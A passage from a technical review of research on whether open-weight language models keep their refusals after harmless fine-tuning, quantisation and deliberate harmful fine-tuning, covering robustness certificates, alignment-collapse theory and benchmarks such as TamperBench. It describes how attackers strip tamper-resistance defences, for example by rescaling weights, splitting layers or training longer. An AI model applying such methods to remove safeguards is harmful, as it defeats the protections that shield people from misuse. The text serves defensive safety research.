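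A fine-tuning service could add the noise itself, since its customers never hold the weights. It would have to accept the loss of ability and keep every customer's model within the guaranteed distance. For Qwen2.5-7B, that limit would rule out even the gentler of the two Alpaca runs.

The bound is also on an expected score, averaged over noised copies of the model. A smoothed score of 0.61 could mean that every noised copy refuses 61% of the prompts, or that 61% of the copies refuse every prompt and the rest refuse none. Chen et al. offer a third theorem to show that a single noised copy will probably score close to the average. But this theorem needs a finite limit on how fast the unsmoothed score can change, and smoothing was introduced to avoid needing one. A pass-or-fail score can jump, so it may have no such limit.

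Finally, the score covers only the AdvBench benchmark, so a bound on it does not apply to other kinds of harmful requests or to jailbreak prompts, to which models are often more sensitive.

### The case for such bounds

Despite these limits, the theorems provide a guarantee that no experiment can. Testing a model against twenty attacks shows only how it responds to those twenty, whereas the bound holds for every dataset, loss function and optimiser that moves the weights the same distance. It covers both careless customers and deliberate attackers, without anyone having to guess their methods.

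It also gives developers a quantity to improve. If they can double σ without lowering the smoothed score, the guaranteed distance doubles too. The bound applies however the model was trained, including with min-max training. There is some evidence that such training helps. Chen et al. tested Gaussian-noise training on GPT-2-size models, where adding noise of 0.035 per weight raised the prediction loss to 7.41 after ordinary training, 5.01 after SAM (a form of min-max training) with a radius of 1, and 3.52 after Gaussian-noise training. These models had no refusal behaviour, so the result concerns basins in general.

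The theorems limit how much a model can learn as well as how much it can forget. Suppose a model has a smoothed score of 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on a new task. If the weights move a distance σ, the safety score can fall by at most 0.29, while the new task score could rise by up to 0.36. The theorems therefore don't rule out useful fine-tuning inside the guaranteed region.

Chen et al. expect the region to become more useful as models grow, because larger models have wider basins and, in theory, need to move a shorter distance to learn something new. They argue that whole fine-tuning runs might eventually fit inside the guaranteed region, but accept that this is not yet true of current models. The basin of Qwen2.5-32B is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model, but doubling σ would extend the halfway distance only from 0.0038 to 0.0077. An attacker's path would also become shorter in a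 larger model, and an attacker has no reason to stop at the edge of the region.

### The case against relying on them

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can create a false sense of security. They discuss certificates for altered inputs, which guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change if the altered input stays within a given distance of the original. Several of their objections also apply to certificates for altered weights.

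A certificate of stability does not show that the stable behaviour is good. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. Similarly, a model that complies with every harmful request has a σ-basin by definition, because noise does not lower its safety score. The size of σ is therefore meaningful only alongside the smoothed score.

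The choice of norm can also mislead, because a certificate for one norm gives much weaker protection under another. For Qwen2.5-7B, an L2 distance of 0.0038 spread evenly over all the weights allows each one to change by only about 0.00000004. An optimiser such as AdamW can move each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that is more than twenty times the allowed change.

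Cullen and colleagues worry most that a company that believes its model has a "guarantee" may neglect its other defences. One reply is that even a small guaranteed improvement is worth having. They agree in principle, but think the word "guarantee" makes people likely to overlook its conditions.

This objection is stronger for open weights than for the classifiers they discuss, because nothing limits how far an attacker moves the weights. The developer can promise nothing beyond the distance the certificate covers. The certificate can still help compare basins, but it cannot justify calling a release safe.

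### A certificate that needs no noise

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) certify the actual weights. They look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region around the current weights in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as an error rate below some limit. This is a form of the claim that loss is low throughout the ball, but the developer can adjust the region's shape.

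Finding the largest region of weights in which the network meets the requirement would take too much computation, so the method searches only simple shapes such as boxes. For each candidate box, it calculates limits on what the network can output with any weights inside the box. The algorithm enlarges the box and applies a growing penalty whenever those limits break the requirement. Because the requirement can be tested only on a finite sample, the method adds a statistical margin to cover other data of the same kind.

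Fine-tuning can then use any data and any algorithm. If an update takes the weights out of the region, the developer moves them back to a point inside it, so the finished model meets the requirement. The guarantee holds without noise and applies to the model that people will use.

The guarantee depends entirely on that last correction. A fine-tuning service or a company updating its own model can apply it, but an attacker with open weights will leave it out. The region may also be too small to be useful, since one containing only the current weights would qualify. The tests covered image classifiers, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages, where accuracy is easier to specify than refusal in a chat model. Cullen and colleagues also point out that this way of calculating limits on a network's output becomes impractical for large, complex models.

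### Guaranteeing time instead of distance

Since an attacker can fine-tune a model as far as they like, a developer might try to guarantee that the attack takes a long time. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a lower limit on the number of updates an attacker needs. The limit must hold for every attack in a stated family.

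The behaviour of a released model does not limit what later fine-tuning can make it do. Suppose a model outputs aX, where X is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is X. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, its output is always zero and gives no information about the answer. But with squared loss, a single gradient step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then always correct.

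Two real networks can also have the same outputs but very different resistance to fine-tuning. In a transformer's attention layers, multiplying the query weights by some factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. Rosati and colleagues did this to BERT-Tiny, a small language model from which they had removed an ability. Fine-tuning restored the ability in 280 steps before the rescaling and in only 25 after it. They used one random seed, though the mathematics behind the result is general. An attacker can rescale the weights before fine-tuning, so a certificate has to hold for the version that fine-tunes fastest among those the attacker can reach.

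Rescaling also exposes a weakness in guarantees about distance. A developer could store every weight at ten times its value and have the program divide by ten before using it. The model would behave identically, but σ and the guaranteed distance would both be ten times as large. An attacker could undo the whole increase by dividing the stored weights by ten.

The earlier paper *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong a guarantee of slow training can be. Its method, SpecDef, relies on gradient descent becoming unstable when its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge factor and inserts layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model answers as before, but its loss is so sharply curved that ordinary fine-tuning either diverges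 or has to take steps too small to be useful. With a factor of 10,000, attempts to restore dangerous biological knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B diverged at all five learning rates tested.

The same paper proves that an attacker can undo this. If the largest singular value is M, splitting each layer into k layers reduces it to the kth root of M. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, it falls to 10, and this adds three layers for each original one. An attacker who recognises SpecDef could also merge its inserted layers back into the ones they compensate for. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, so Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef against accidental misuse but not as security against a determined attacker.

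They also doubt that flattening a loss will slow an attacker down, since flatness allows larger steps. This objection applies most directly to Booster and Antibody, which flatten the harmful loss that an attacker minimises, and less directly to Vaccine and SAM applied to refusals, which flatten a different loss. Nguyen and colleagues take the opposite view in their work on model immunisation, extending the theory to favour plateaus as well as high curvature. They report that this protects models in experiments, including against attacks with purely harmful data and varied training settings.

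## Does safety survive harmless fine-tuning and compression?

Safety often does not survive harmless fine-tuning, which can remove most of a model's refusals. Compression, which rounds the weights to save memory, weakens refusals in some models but not in others. Min-max training before release has given some protection against fine-tuning on clean data for narrow tasks, but the studies described here did not test it against compression.

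### Why harmless training reaches the unsafe directions

Models tolerate large random changes to their weights, yet fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can break their refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026) suggests this is because safety depends on a few directions in weight space along which the alignment loss curves steeply, and training on a new task can eventually move the weights along them, even if it doesn't at first.

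The paper measures this curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly the probabilities of the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. For a model that has learned its safety data perfectly, F equals the Hessian of the alignment loss. A random step of length η in n dimensions then raises the loss on average by about

η²/(2n) × the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

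Suppose ten directions out of seven billion have a curvature of 1,000 and the rest are flat. A random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.000000007, while a step of the same length along one of the ten raises it by 5.

Fine-tuning steps are not random, but a maths dataset has little to do with refusals, so we might expect its gradient to miss the ten steep directions too. According to the paper, this holds for the first few updates, but its argument concerns the later ones.

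### The fourth-power law

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the released weights, and K the Hessian of that loss. Let t be the training time, which for plain gradient descent is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + ½t² K g.

The first term is a straight line down the initial slope. The second appears because the slope changes as the weights move. The paper's alignment instability condition has three parts:

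- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions contain nearly all the curvature of the alignment loss, and each of them has a curvature of at least λ.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient g has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** The vector K g does have a component in them. Call its length c.

Under these conditions the straight-line term contributes almost nothing to movement in the sensitive directions, so the drift there is about ½ct². The alignment loss rises with the square of the drift:

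rise in alignment loss ≈ ½λ(½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8.

A simple example is a model with a harmless weight x and a safety-critical weight y, both starting at zero. The new task's loss is −x − xy and the alignment loss is 50y², so λ is 100. The task's gradient is (−1, 0) at the start, so training at first changes only x. Once x has grown, the task loss also slopes along y, so y starts to change too.

| Training time | Drift in y | Rise in alignment loss |
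|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen, so a model can look safe for a while and then seem to fail suddenly, even though the underlying loss rises smoothly.

### What the law assumes

The derivation applies to early training with infinitesimal steps on the full dataset. Real fine-tuning uses random batches, finite steps and optimisers such as AdamW that rescale each update. The main proof also assumes that the released model reproduces its safety data perfectly, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. If the first gradient overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions, the loss grows as t² at first, and the t⁴ term matters only later.

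The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the alignment loss subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, while the predicted rise is proportional to t⁴. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the rise. The toy model avoids this because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic. For a real model, the proof would need an extra assumption of that kind.

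The loss of alignment is inevitable only if c is large enough, although the paper calls it inevitable. Nobody measured c in a language model because, according to the paper, the calculation would take too much computation.

### What the experiments tested

The experiments test the low-rank condition and the link between harmful answers and movement in the sensitive directions, but not the fourth power.

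For the low-rank condition, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each to 4,096 numbers and built F from them. F's curvatures fell off steeply. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero curvatures.

They then fine-tuned two small models and had another model grade the answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

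| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

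Fine-tuning on the same hundred maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but hardly affected Llama. A difference in c could explain this, but so could many other things. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama with LoRA stayed at its original level on two of the datasets.

The chosen Alpaca examples were an exception to the link between overlap and harm under full fine-tuning. They damaged Qwen almost as much as openly harmful data did, but the weight changes they caused did not clearly overlap more with the sensitive directions than those from ordinary data. The overlap score also uses only the total weight change, so it cannot distinguish training that turned towards the sensitive directions partway through from training that moved towards them from the start.

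### What flattening could change

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* does not analyse min-max training, but its formula suggests what such training could achieve, though this inference is untested. Flattening the alignment loss lowers its curvature, λ. The time until the loss reaches a given level is proportional to λ^(−1/4), so reducing λ sixteenfold only doubles that time, and reducing it a hundredfold multiplies it by about 3.2.

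Flattening would therefore delay the damage without preventing it. The other factor, c, depends partly on the user's task, which the developer does not know. The formula also treats λ as fixed, but the curvature changes as the weights move.

### Where sharpness returns

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) measured how that curvature changes. It attributes the loss of refusals to the model's last layers. In its account, the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but the last layers no longer route that information to a refusal.

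The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, which made most layers about a hundred times flatter. They measured sharpness as the largest curvature in each weight matrix, estimated from 100 harmful prompts with refusals. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 Alpaca examples. The middle layers became flatter still, but sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output back to the embedding. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sharpness for that skill rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

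By this measure the model was already very flat before it lost most of its refusals. That is a warning for min-max training, but the measure is flawed because it averages squared gradients, which shrink when the model refuses with near certainty and grow when it stops doing so. The prompts also came from the model's own safety training set, so the initial flatness may partly reflect how well it had learned them. The later sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals as well as a cause.

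Three further findings bear on the routing account:

- **Intermediate predictions.** The researchers decoded each layer's embedding as if it were the final one. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.
- **Swapping activations.** Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about the last layer, because almost nothing happens between that output and the choice of the next word. Copying it would transfer the behaviour wherever the damage had occurred.
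- **Quick recovery.** Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 samples, and fifty did so after 5,000. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model afresh what counts as harmful.

Recovery is the most convincing of the three. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a compatible result, that a simple linear classifier can still detect harmful requests from the model's internal signals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found the strongest degradation across the middle-to-late layers, not just the last one.

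The researchers also chose Alpaca examples whose gradients pointed least towards harmful behaviour. With one selection method, using these examples lowered the unmodified Llama model's attack success rate from 76.2% to 52.7%. Avoiding the harmful direction at the start helped but was far from enough, which fits the idea that the fine-tuning path bends later.

### Gentler fine-tuning

The same paper tested whether gentler fine-tuning preserves refusals. It compared ordinary full fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, an adaptive version of SAM that scales each weight's perturbation to the weight's size. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Before this fine-tuning, the rates were 0% for the models with extra safety training and 6% to 7% for the other two.

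| Model | 100 samples: full | ASAM | LoRA | 5,000 samples: full | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| + 256 safety examples | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| + 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
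| + 256 safety examples | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| + 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

Across the six models, ASAM lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28 points with 100 samples and 11 points with 5,000. LoRA lowered it by 63 and 36 points, respectively. However, ASAM helped the Llama model with the most safety training about equally with both sample sizes.

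Full fine-tuning was unusually destructive here, cutting the unmodified Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 samples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3% after 5,000 samples. The LoRA columns may be a better guide to what happens in practice, because a user would probably reject a model that had lost as much ability as full fine-tuning removed. Even with LoRA, larger datasets removed many refusals.

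These results are not evidence for min-max alignment training, because the researchers applied ASAM during the later fine-tuning, which the developer of an open model does not control. ASAM also flattened the loss of the new task, not the alignment loss.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. With four bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. If seven billion weights have a typical size of 0.02, rounding changes each by roughly 0.002 and moves the weight vector a distance of about 150. This is thousands of times the radius of 0.01 used in the SAM experiments on unlearning, so the min-max objective provides no guarantee that refusal behaviour will survive quantisation.

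Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested how harmless fine-tuning and compression affect the safety of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, and measured attack success with a classifier built for HarmBench, the moderation model Llama Guard 3, and a search for refusal phrases.

| Change | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase | Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks |
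|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 67.8% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 65.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% | 56.0% |
| Weight noise, strongest level | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% | 59.9% |
| Activation noise, 5% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 65.0% |
| Activation noise, 12% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% | 51.8% |

Activations are the signals inside the model, and the percentages give the size of the noise relative to the activations' normal variation. Rounding only the weights doubled harmful compliance, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points.

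Under the stronger changes, the three tests give conflicting results, probably because the model's output was deteriorating. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to four bits, and its language ability collapsed. The phrase search then counted every attack as a success, while the HarmBench classifier counted none.

With only its weights rounded, Qwen2-7B-Instruct became no less safe. Its attack success rate on the HarmBench classifier went from 29.7% to 27.7%.

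### Does the particular rounding error matter?

Other studies also found that the effect varies from model to model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of text quality stayed stable or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the drop. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods.

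Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether the size of the rounding error or its exact pattern causes the change in safety behaviour. In a preregistered study of three small models, 4-bit rounding made Llama-3.2-3B comply with fewer jailbreak prompts (down from 45.0% to 34.8%). It made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful answer already started for it (up from 18.0% to 24.2%). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

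Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size, by shuffling the real errors or drawing Gaussian noise. Over six draws, the average change was −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen2.5. Scaling the real errors up or down changed the effect roughly in proportion. Reversing their sign appeared to reverse the effect, although the reversed results were not significant on their own.

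This fits the landscape measurements, in which models withstand random weight changes but not certain specific ones. Rounding shifts the weights in one specific direction, and whether that harms refusals depends on the model and the method. Llama's lower compliance was not clearly a gain in safety, because the rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Rounding to eight bits produced no significant change in any of the three models.

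### Refining alignment with zeroth-order optimisation

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals withstand these changes by adding a short stage after safety training. It uses zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients without a backward pass. The developer draws a random direction v, measures the loss L a small distance β away on either side, and uses

[L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

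as the estimated gradient. If the loss is 0.52 on one side and 0.50 on the other, with β = 0.01, the estimate is 1 × v, and the update moves the weights against v.

On average, this procedure lowers the loss under Gaussian noise, so it is closer to Gaussian-noise training than to min-max training. Liu and colleagues prove that one small step reduces the gap between the average loss with noise and the loss without it. The proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, which is unlikely after 100 training steps.

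They ran 100 ordinary steps of safety training and then ten zeroth-order steps. One version updated all layers, and another updated only the four layers where noise and rounding raised the safety loss most. The table gives attack success against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

| Change | Original | After 100 ordinary steps | + zeroth-order, all layers | + zeroth-order, four layers |
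|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, strongest level above | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order steps added at most 2.4 points. They took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary stage, and used about a third as much memory.

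The weight-noise row is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Zeroth-order steps are supposed to make a model less sensitive to random weight changes, but updating all layers had no effect on this sensitivity. Updating four layers gave a small gain, but updating layers chosen by two unrelated methods gave the same result, 10.7%.

The gain under 4-bit rounding may also be partly luck. Before rounding, the models refined with different layer choices all had an attack success rate of 7.0% and almost identical language ability. After rounding, their attack success rates ranged from 9.0% to 13.7%. If tiny differences in the weights can produce different rounding errors, as Kaya's results would suggest, a drop from 9.0% to 6.7% is weak evidence of greater robustness.

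### Which harmless changes the evidence covers

Tests of whether models trained to withstand perturbations before release still refuse after clean fine-tuning have mostly used film reviews as the fine-tuning data. VAA helped in these tests, while Vaccine's results were mixed. Tests of LoX, which is not a min-max method, also used maths problems and general instructions.

Perin and colleagues compared LoX with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. When these examples made up 2.5% of the data, the attack success rate was 4% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 0% on Dolly, compared with 9% and 7% for LoX. Both methods gave 0% on maths. Users who add safety examples can therefore protect refusals at least as well as LoX does, and protection built into the weights matters most for users who don't add them.

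The quantisation and noise results come from ordinary aligned models and models with zeroth-order refinement. None of these studies compressed a model trained with Vaccine, VAA or SAM, and Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their refined models. The studies also did not test pruning (deleting weights), merging two models, continued pre-training or later reinforcement learning, and none fine-tuned a robustly aligned model on harmless data and then quantised it.

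## Does safety survive deliberate harmful fine-tuning?

Safety rarely survives deliberate harmful fine-tuning if the attacker can choose how long to train. In the largest test of continued training, every defended model ended up more harmful than it began. Harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate tested for only one combination of method and model, and that model had lost much of its general ability before the attack.

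### Why early evaluations misled

In 2024, some defences appeared to withstand heavy attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Models trained with RepNoise, a defence that pushes internal signals for harmful text towards random noise, still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

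Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both defences on the models the original teams had released. Neither defence uses a bounded perturbation, but the main weakness was in the original evaluations, which used a fixed amount of training and only a few configurations. Other teams had tested their defences in much the same way.

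Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attack on RepNoise with the same model, code and settings. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. They then shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate but showed only one of many possible outcomes.

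TAR had the same problem. The version Qi and colleagues tested was meant to stop attackers from restoring biological weapons knowledge, as measured by WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. In the original evaluation, two attacks had failed completely and a third had raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The attacks succeeded more consistently with different training software and small changes to the configuration. TAR's protection seemed to depend on fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps.

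Averaging results across attacks also hid failures. One TAR evaluation averaged 28 attacks, and the two that used LoRA largely defeated the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would still be below 28%, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and others, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. Independent testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

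### What happens when the attacker keeps training

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues published a simpler test. They assumed that a defence works against the attack its developers tried, then ran the same kind of attack for longer. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where testers check that running an attack for twice as long does not make it more successful. They did not adapt the attack to any defence, so a failure could not be due to a cleverer attack.

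Six defences were each built on four models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-based unlearning train the model against bounded perturbations. Booster limits the effect of one simulated harmful step. CTRAP and SDD are designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

Zloczower and colleagues attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs. The attack trained LoRA matrices on harmful examples alone for three passes through the data. At 21 checkpoints in each run, they measured the StrongREJECT score on 1,000 unseen harmful prompts and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way.

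All 72 runs ended with a higher StrongREJECT score than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, the score rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

Every run failed the strict threshold from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, though some only narrowly. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the undefended model ended with a harm score of 0.528, and the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527. All six met the lenient threshold, which only requires less harm than in an undefended model, but the defences made almost no practical difference.

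### The bounded-perturbation methods

Vaccine, VAA and SAM-based unlearning account for 36 of the 72 runs. On Llama-3.1, they did no better than the other three defences. Their results differed greatly among the other models. The table gives results at the highest learning rate, with one CTRAP run for comparison.

| Defence and model | StrongREJECT score | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
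| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |

The Vaccine run is the clearest failure of the four. The attack made the model far more harmful and also better at answering ordinary questions, which is what an attacker wants.

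The VAA result on Qwen3 is harder to judge. Harmfulness rose and then partly fell, while general ability dropped to about the level of guessing on four-option questions. An attacker would gain little from the final model but could keep a checkpoint from before the collapse. In the CTRAP run, the model lost much less ability than the defence is designed to remove, so the attacker kept most of what the model could do.

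The Zephyr model defended with SAM-based unlearning was already more harmful at release than the other defended versions. This may reflect how the method was adapted to refusals as much as the method itself.

### Is VAA on Zephyr a real success?

VAA kept Zephyr's StrongREJECT score at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and all three learning rates. No other pairing in the study did this. But VAA had already damaged the model's general ability, and StrongREJECT also grades answer quality, so the model could score low just because its answers are poor.

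That explanation is probably incomplete. VAA on Qwen3 and Vaccine on Llama-2 started with similar ability, at 0.455 and 0.451, and both became considerably more harmful, so low ability on multiple-choice questions does not by itself keep the harmfulness score down. VAA may have made Zephyr's refusals unusually durable, or damaged the model's writing in a way those questions do not detect. Separate figures for refusals and answer quality would help to show which.

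The result also comes from a single random seed at each learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that the attack made only three passes through one dataset, and that they cannot say whether VAA would hold under a longer one. They varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples the attacker had. They also used the same ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, including VAA, so these questions are not an independent test.

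### TamperBench: letting the attacker choose the settings

TamperBench, published by Hossain and colleagues in February 2026, uses an automated search to try 40 configurations of almost every attack on every model. It reports the most harmful result in which the model loses no more than a tenth of its ability. The nine kinds of tampering include harmful fine-tuning with and without LoRA, fine-tuning in another language, harmless fine-tuning, and changes to the model's internal signals.

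All 21 models exceeded 0.74 in the worst case, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually harmful fine-tuning that also taught the model to respond to a jailbreak prompt, but plain harmful fine-tuning came close, so an attacker did not need an unusual technique.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Low ability can also make a model look resistant to attack. The smallest Qwen3 base model looked more resistant than the eight-billion-parameter version, with an average score of 0.76 after malicious attacks compared with 0.84. But the two refused about equally often, and the smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing.

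Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had already defended and released. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The others gave little or no protection against malicious attacks. None of the five was trained with the min-max methods described earlier, although one used latent adversarial training, which also perturbs a model's internal signals.

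These scores are not directly comparable with those from the continued-training study because the two teams used different versions of the StrongREJECT judge. When Hossain and colleagues switched to a fine-tuned judge like the one in that study, the average score for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

### Defences retrained from scratch

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues used default settings to apply seven defences to Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B. This gave 21 newly defended models.

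Of the seven methods, only T-Vaccine trains against a bounded embedding perturbation. Both Llama models lost most of their MMLU-Pro score under it, yet their average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The limit on lost ability is not very informative here, because it allows a further drop of a tenth from a score that was already near 8%. These tests show that T-Vaccine's default settings transfer badly to newer models, but not how a well-tuned version would perform.

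Booster and three other defences changed the average by no more than 0.04 on the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen3. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-tuned Llama and had no effect on the other two models.

One objection is that developers designed several of these methods for weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR against a much shorter attack with little harmful data, then tested them against it. Booster reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-tuned Llama. After the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

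A defence can therefore work well against an attacker who stays within a narrow limit and fail almost completely against one who exceeds it. This tuned comparison did not include T-Vaccine, so it provides no direct evidence about bounded perturbations.

### How quickly protection weakens

*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from fine-tuning models defended with Vaccine and RepNoise on data that was 10% harmful. A few steps were enough for the models to start learning harmful behaviour. As training continued, both models' harmful scores rose significantly, though more slowly than those of a model with standard alignment. Vaccine's first author also worked on this study, so the criticism comes partly from one of the defences' own developers.

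Their results after a full fine-tuning run on Llama-2-7B show how uneven Vaccine's protection is. The table gives harmful scores.

| Fine-tuning task and harmful share | Plain alignment | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths, 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| GSM8K maths, 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 |
| GSM8K maths, 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| Film reviews, 10% | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| News, 10% | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| AlpacaEval instructions, 10% | 23.1 | 34.7 |

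Vaccine helped considerably on maths, made little difference on film reviews and news, and made things worse on general instructions. Whether it appeared to help or backfire also depended on the test prompts. With 10% harmful data, Vaccine scored better than plain alignment on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse (49.8 against 57.5, where lower is better), but much worse on AdvBench (49.6 against 17.7).

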